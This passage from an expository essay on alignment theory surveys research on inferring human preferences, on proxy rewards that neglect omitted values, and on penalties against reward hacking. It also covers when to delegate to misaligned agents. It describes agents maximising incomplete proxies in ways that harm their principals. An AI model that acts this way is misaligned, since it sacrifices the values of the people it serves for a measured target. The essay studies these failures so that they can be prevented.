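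This agrees in part with a suggestion from the discussion of Demski's post that beliefs differ from ideal utilities because only beliefs change with new information. But new information alone is not enough to separate the two, because a rotated pair of beliefs and utilities also keeps its utilities fixed as information arrives and leads to the same choices after every update. The calculation works because the sailor and the observer know the forecast probabilities from an outside source. It also needs utilities that do not depend on the forecast, and forecasts or actions that shift the probabilities of the states in enough different ways. Drèze concedes that this last condition will fail in many situations, perhaps most.

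All of these methods rely on the principal's judgement of states it may never have experienced. A householder who knows nothing about gas may give the wrong answer about a leak, and nobody can ask about a state no one has thought of.

### Comparing recordings

Beliefs matter less if people judge events that they can see. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study people who compare short recordings of an agent's behaviour. They assume that a person scores a recording by adding up the rewards in it and the future reward the person expects after its last state:

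score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + F(s_T).

In the alternative method from Van Roy's lecture notes, the function r expresses the person's goals, and F expresses their possibly mistaken beliefs about what would happen next.

In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. Recording A has a penalty of 1 unit and ends at the left edge of a grid, while recording B has a penalty of 2 and ends elsewhere. Someone who believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, prefers A. Someone who believes the left edge is a dead end may prefer B, even though both people have the same values r and differ only in their beliefs F. An earlier model scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one, which depends on the person's beliefs. If an agent using this model knows that the grid doesn't wrap around but the person believes it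 does, the agent will infer a large reward on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that r is recoverable under two assumptions. First, some reward function expresses the person's preferences over lotteries between endless futures. Second, the person prefers one recording to another exactly when they prefer the endless future they imagine following it, in a world where the starting point has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. Then some r and F reproduce all the person's comparisons, and in every such pair r expresses the person's preferences over futures. The person's beliefs change r only by a constant, the average reward they expect per step, which doesn't affect the ranking of futures.

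When two recordings end in the same state, F is the same for both, so the person's choice between them depends only on the rewards. Mr Smith's bets don't allow this comparison, because he has to choose before the outcome is known.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. Only one of them believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The simulated people compared recordings three states long. The test left out pairs that ended in the same state, to make the task harder. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Learning was much slower when the expected future rewards were larger, and faster when all recordings ended in the same state.

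The method also works if people ignore the future, because F is then zero. Leaving out F when people do think ahead is a more serious mistake, because it causes the same confusion of means with ends that made the three-state example fail.

These tests show that the method works when simulated people choose exactly as it assumes, but not how well the model describes real people. Van Roy reports no test with people in his later lecture notes. He also warns that people may divide the world into different states than the agent does, in which case the agent has to learn those states as well as their rewards.

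For rare states, recordings have the same advantage as direct questions. A householder who watches a simulated gas leak gives it full weight, instead of a thousandth of that weight because a leak is unlikely. This only works if someone thought to include a leak in the recordings.

### When the principal's rationality is also unknown

So far the principal's choices have followed its beliefs and values, at least on average. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and tries to infer both the reward function and the planner.

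Without further assumptions, the principal's reward function can't be inferred from its choices, because every reward function fits them. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. Whatever policy an agent then follows, some reward function that fits the observations gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

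- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person wants only to perform the very actions they perform, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates exactly the actions they perform, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these programs is little longer than a description of the policy, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because it has to generate the policy. An explanation that correctly separates a person's goals from their biases contains more information, so it is probably longer. The same choices can also be explained at almost the same length by reversing those goals and having the planner pursue the opposite of its goals. A traveller who picks Cardiff may love it, or may hate it and reliably choose what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends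 on the programming language, and their argument that the result holds for all reasonable languages is only partly formal.

This ambiguity is worse than the one about Mr Smith, because the mirror image turns the best outcome into the worst, while rescaling Mr Smith's probabilities and utilities never changes which of two sums he prefers within a state. Further experiments in other environments don't help, since the observer already knows everything the person would do.

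Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or planning that it cannot get from observation. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. Marklund and Van Roy make one when they suppose that people choose the recording they prefer more than half the time. This rules out the possibility that people have the opposite preferences and usually choose the recording they like less. Demski's proposal needs such an assumption too. He mostly sets irrationality aside, but concedes that an AI guided by a person's beliefs would have to decide which of those beliefs are irrational.

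## Larger differences: missing values and the decision to delegate

A utility that someone writes down or infers from choices may omit something the principal values. Suppose the principal's utility is U = A + B + C + D and the proxy is W = A + B. Writing W as U + εV gives ε = 1 and V = −(C + D), so the difference is not small. If C or D can fall without limit, so can the principal's utility.

### What happens to an omitted attribute

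*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies such omissions in a world with limited resources. A state of the world consists of L numerical attributes that the principal cares about, each with a minimum value. Raising any attribute increases the principal's utility but uses more resources, and the agent can only reach states within the resource limit. The proxy utility rises with each of the J attributes it includes, where J is less than L. The agent changes the state gradually, and its proxy utility approaches the highest value possible within the resource limit.

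If the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could raise W by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not yet be the best one under W.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and U is their sum. Limited attention and screen space limit A² + B² + C² + D² to 100. The proxy contains only A and B, which are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the principal's optimum is 5 for each attribute, with U = 20.

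The table compares leaving out C and D with milder errors, in which the proxy gives them less weight, W = A + B + (1 − ε)(C + D). The last column gives the general bound on regret, which is ε times the V that the agent gains.

| ε | A and B | C and D | U | Regret | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 each | 4.73 each | 19.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 each | 3.16 each | 18.97 | 1.03 | 1.84 |
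| 1 | 7.07 each | 0 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 10 |

Undervaluing C and D by a tenth barely lowers the principal's utility, whereas omitting them loses more than a quarter of the achievable utility. The agent can even leave the principal worse off than before it acted. If the system starts with A and B at 3 and C and D at 6, U starts at 18 and ends at 14.14. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated their example, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

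### Losses without limit

The loss in this example is limited because each attribute uses resources equal to its square. A negative value would therefore use resources too, so the agent has no reason to push C or D below zero.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simpler example that we can extend to show an unlimited loss. The principal values happiness x and beauty y equally, so U = x + y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. U is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. The proxy is x alone, so the agent lowers y to its minimum.

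| Minimum of y | Final x | Final U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering y from 0 to −10 raises x by only 0.07, but the proxy gives the agent no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when such losses are possible. Their condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of affordable states that give the principal at least u is compact (closed and bounded), ignoring the attributes' minimums. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are unaffordable or worse than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, the agent leaves the principal with a utility of at most u whenever the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

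Diminishing returns make the condition plausible. It holds, for example, if U and the cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows, and no attribute's marginal cost gets close to zero. Neth also describes a case where it fails, in which U = x + 2y, x + y is at most 5, and the proxy is y. The agent gives up one unit of x for each unit of y it gains, and every such trade raises U by 1. The agent therefore does exactly what the principal wants, although the proxy omits x.

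### When an incomplete proxy does harm

According to Neth, the compactness condition is in one way too weak to explain the harm. It shows what would happen if the minimums were low enough, but they may not be. In his example with minimums of zero, an agent that starts at x = y = 2 raises U from 4 to 4.25.

In another way, the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility with a lower limit. If we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), the ranking of states does not change, so the agent still ends in the same state. But compactness fails, because every feasible state has a utility above zero, however low x and y are.

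Neth proposes two conditions that depend only on how the principal ranks states:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that is best for the principal, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

An agent that maximises the proxy drives all omitted attributes to their minimums. Under Minimal Balance, therefore, no state that is optimal under the proxy is optimal for the principal. Under Actual Balance, the agent eventually leaves the principal worse off than at the start. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the agent starts at x = y = 3, but not if it starts at x = y = 2. At x = y = 3, U is 6, and no feasible state with y = 0 gives more than 4.25.

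These conditions are easier to accept than compactness, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it is meant to explain, and whether it holds depends on the case. The rest of the argument requires every attribute to compete for the same resources, which does not always happen. A factory's production target may omit the workers' health, but if sick workers produce less, a manager who pursues the target still has a reason to protect their health. Neth adds that an agent may lack the control to push every omitted attribute to its minimum, though he thinks it unwise to rely on this.

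He also compares the harm with the cost of finding out what the principal wants. In his example, the regret from maximising the proxy is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, so measuring beauty and maximising the true utility is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Compared with the status quo, maximising the proxy leaves the principal 1.75 worse off from a start at x = y = 3 and 0.25 better off from a start at x = y = 2.

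### How the principal can still gain

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing the omitted attributes. Any gain under a suitable proxy is then also a gain for the principal. In Neth's example, an agent that starts at x = y = 2 and must leave y alone can raise x to 4, which gives U = 6 instead of 4.25. But as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, it is hard to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

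The principal can also intervene at regular intervals to change the proxy or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because the agent might greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first intervention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for attributes in the proxy. The principal should then include in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. Near the current state, any rise in this proxy also raises U, but the principal has to update the proxy as the state changes.

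Combining the two remedies leads to the best state if U and the cost are smooth and returns diminish suitably. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent leaves the others unchanged. In the recommendation example, the most sensitive attributes are those with the lowest values. From A = B = 3 and C = D = 6, the agent first trades C for A, which raises U from 18 to 19.49. It then trades D for B, which raises U to 19.97, and further steps bring U as close to 20 as we like.

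Neth objects that this method requires the principal to measure every attribute and its effect on U. A principal who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest strategy of maximising the best available proxy until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, and the principal must still notice when U is falling. That may be difficult if the damage appears late or has several possible causes.

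Neth concludes that these results create a dilemma for anyone who applies decision theory. A broad utility function may capture everything that matters, but nobody can write it down, while a narrow one, such as income, is usable but omits too much. People with consistent preferences automatically maximise some utility function, but this doesn't resolve the dilemma, because people can have consistent preferences whatever their aims. Neth argues that decision procedures which maximise a function are therefore often self-defeating in the long run, and he applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

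The argument is strongest against maximising one fixed metric indefinitely. The theorems describe the state the agent approaches, but not how quickly it gets there or when the harm begins. Neth accepts that a proxy can be useful in the short run. A government that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between two bridges is far from pushing every unmeasured attribute to its minimum.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

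Perhaps a designer could avoid these failures by providing a more detailed proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much detail would be needed under certain assumptions. In their model, a designer gives the agent a proxy reward for every outcome. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieves it.

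Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points:

- The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained controller, for instance, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the expected true reward when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function chosen without any such information. This agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal.

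Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. They set a safety threshold v between the two and call performance below it catastrophic, so how bad a catastrophe is depends on where one sets v.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent is to reach v:

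bits ≥ (1/α) · [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))].

Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the agent with the arbitrary goal obtains. A capable agent has some average chance of being able to bring about each outcome, and α is the highest of these chances.

A simplified version of their special case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. Suppose also that the outcomes are sorted at random into a billion groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to be useful in every group. For the agent to choose a safe outcome half the time, the proxy needs on average at least 2.33 bits of information per group, which is the value of the square bracket for v = 0.5 and b = 0.01. Since the groups are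 independent, the requirements add up to 2.33 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes.

An ordinary laptop can store that much, but Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. In their example of a coding agent, each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. One record might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of them to allow for outcomes that prove unattainable.

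The theorem does not establish these figures, because the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. With v = 0.5, the bracket reaches one terabyte only if b is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That might be realistic if almost every possible record is meaningless noise and all noise is catastrophic, but this is an assumption about the world.

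### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known classes whose members share the same reward. The chance α then refers to a whole class. Suppose each class contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. If the outcomes in a class are always attainable together, the limit is still 2.33 billion bits. If they are attainable independently, about one class in a thousand contains an attainable outcome, and the limit falls to about 2,330 bits, less than 300 bytes.

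Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem, but their argument uses the first of these cases. Similar outcomes probably tend to be attainable together, though rarely without exception. The size of the requirement therefore remains uncertain.

The true reward must also be independent of which outcomes turn out to be attainable. If attainable outcomes were safe more often than unattainable ones, the agent would need less guidance, and the proof would no longer apply.

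Restricting rewards to outcomes also matters. An instruction to do nothing takes only a few bits, but a reward for outcomes can't express it, because the outcome of doing nothing differs between environments. Even a proxy that gives all outcomes the same reward would not keep this agent idle, since the model breaks ties by outcome rather than by policy.

Most importantly, the designer must finalize the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In the example with a billion groups, a designer who could wait until the agent had found the attainable group would only need to describe safe outcomes in that group. The limit would fall from 2.33 billion bits to 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback as a remedy, and this calculation shows how much it could help.

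### Staying close to a known policy

The designer can also limit how far the agent departs from harmless behaviour. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies, each equally likely, and maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the starting probabilities).

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and λ sets how strongly the agent optimises. Under a result called Goldilocks' Law, however few bits the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The proof requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in their true performance.

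The proof uses a proxy that is mostly noise plus a small multiple of the true reward. For example, suppose one of two starting policies has a true reward of 1 and the other has 0, and the proxy is random noise plus one hundredth of the true reward. The expected true reward starts at 0.5 and at first rises by 0.0025 per unit of λ. So the gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show which λ a designer should choose.

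*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, offers a more practical guarantee. We can derive a bound from the correlation between proxy and true reward that their definition of reward hacking requires under a reference policy. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals

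r · (true reward) + √(1 − r²) · Z,

where Z is an error that does not correlate with the true reward and also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new policy can raise the average of Z by at most √χ². The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new policy changes the share of time spent in each state, and for shares p and reference shares q it equals Σ(p − q)²/q. Therefore

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

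The three-state example from the section on sequential decisions shows how informative this is. With the M/20 proxy and the same coin-tossing reference policy, r is 0.996. The table gives the results in the original units.

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.005 | at least +0.45 | +0.49 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 100.5 | at least −1.48 | −1.48 |

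The proxy favours staying at the instrumental goal, but an agent that maximised the guaranteed change would always move, as the principal wants.

Penalising differences between the action probabilities of the two policies, a common alternative, would hardly help here. Both policies in the table replace a coin toss with a fixed action at almost every step, so their Kullback–Leibler penalties are nearly equal, at about 0.69 per step. Only the time spent in each state shows that one of them is unusual. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend a chi-squared penalty on states and actions for this reason, and they report that it prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in several realistic settings, including training language models from human feedback.

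The guarantee still depends on a good reference policy. If that policy never visits some state, χ² is infinite for every policy that does, so the bound gives no guarantee for those policies. An omitted attribute that hardly varies under the reference policy will also barely lower the correlation, so a high correlation is reassuring only for an agent that stays close to the reference policy.

### When delegation still pays

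A principal may do better by delegating to an imperfect agent than by acting alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation as a decision under uncertainty about the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach (the decision problems it can access).

They first ask when the principal should be willing to delegate any decision, no matter what it is. Dorst and colleagues had already answered this for a principal and agent who share the same utility. The principal must totally trust the agent, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must come to expect it to be at least t as well.

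Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter condition for delegation when the principal's and agent's utilities may differ. Suppose the principal learns exactly what the agent believes and values. If she then prefers one act to another, the agent must prefer it too. To see why, suppose she would prefer a but the agent would choose b. We can construct two acts that match a and b if the agent has these beliefs and values, and are identical to each other otherwise. Delegating the choice between these two acts would make her worse off on average.

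The proof requires a set of acts rich enough to build such pairs. Like the lottery theorem, it allows no disagreement because it covers every possible choice. A principal who knows what kind of decision the agent will face can tolerate more disagreement.

One of their examples shows how accuracy and values trade off. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, or leave it closed and get nothing. On her own, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can first look into another box, which rules out one of the three values. If he shared her utility, he would leave the first box closed only after ruling out 8, and her average would rise to 2.33.

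But Bob also has a private interest in opening the box, equally likely to be a bonus of 4 or a penalty of 3. With the bonus, he always opens the box, so Alice gets 2 on average. With the penalty, he opens it only after ruling out −5, and she gets 1.83. Her overall average is 1.92, less than the 2 she would get by always opening the box herself, so she should not delegate. Bob's information raises her average by 0.33, but his different interests lower it by 0.42.

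This choice set is finite, so it also has a threshold. Any bonus below 1 or penalty below 1.5 would not change any of Bob's choices, and Alice would get the full 2.33.

An agent's reach, meaning the options it has access to, can outweigh both factors. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each faces one box chosen at random from those they have access to. Alice has access to three boxes, worth 2, 0 and 0 on average if she decides well. Bob has access to the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. Alice's average is 0.67 and Bob's is 1.9, so she should delegate even if he charges her a fee of 1. Herrmann and colleagues point out that in an extreme case she could benefit from an agent that tries to minimise her payoff, if its worst option is better than her best.

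Their general rule compares scores instead of average payoffs, and a lower score is better. For gambles that one can accept or reject, the score is the winnings missed by rejecting gambles minus the average payoff, which is the winnings minus the losses from accepted gambles. The score therefore penalises an agent for missing opportunities that the principal might never have had without the agent.

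If Alice wants the highest average payoff, comparing payoffs is safer. In a third example, Bob gives less weight to large sums than Alice does and charges 50 for his help. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should hire him, but his choices earn her only 22.9 on average before the fee, so she would do better to leave the box closed.

Delegation can also turn out worse when the agent is able to change more. In Neth's example, a principal who starts at x = y = 2 gains 0.25 from an agent that can't lower beauty below 0, but loses 9.68 from an agent with the same proxy that can lower it to −10. When the stakes are low and decisions recur, the principal can try an agent and compare the results. Herrmann and colleagues note that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because a single trial may do too much harm.
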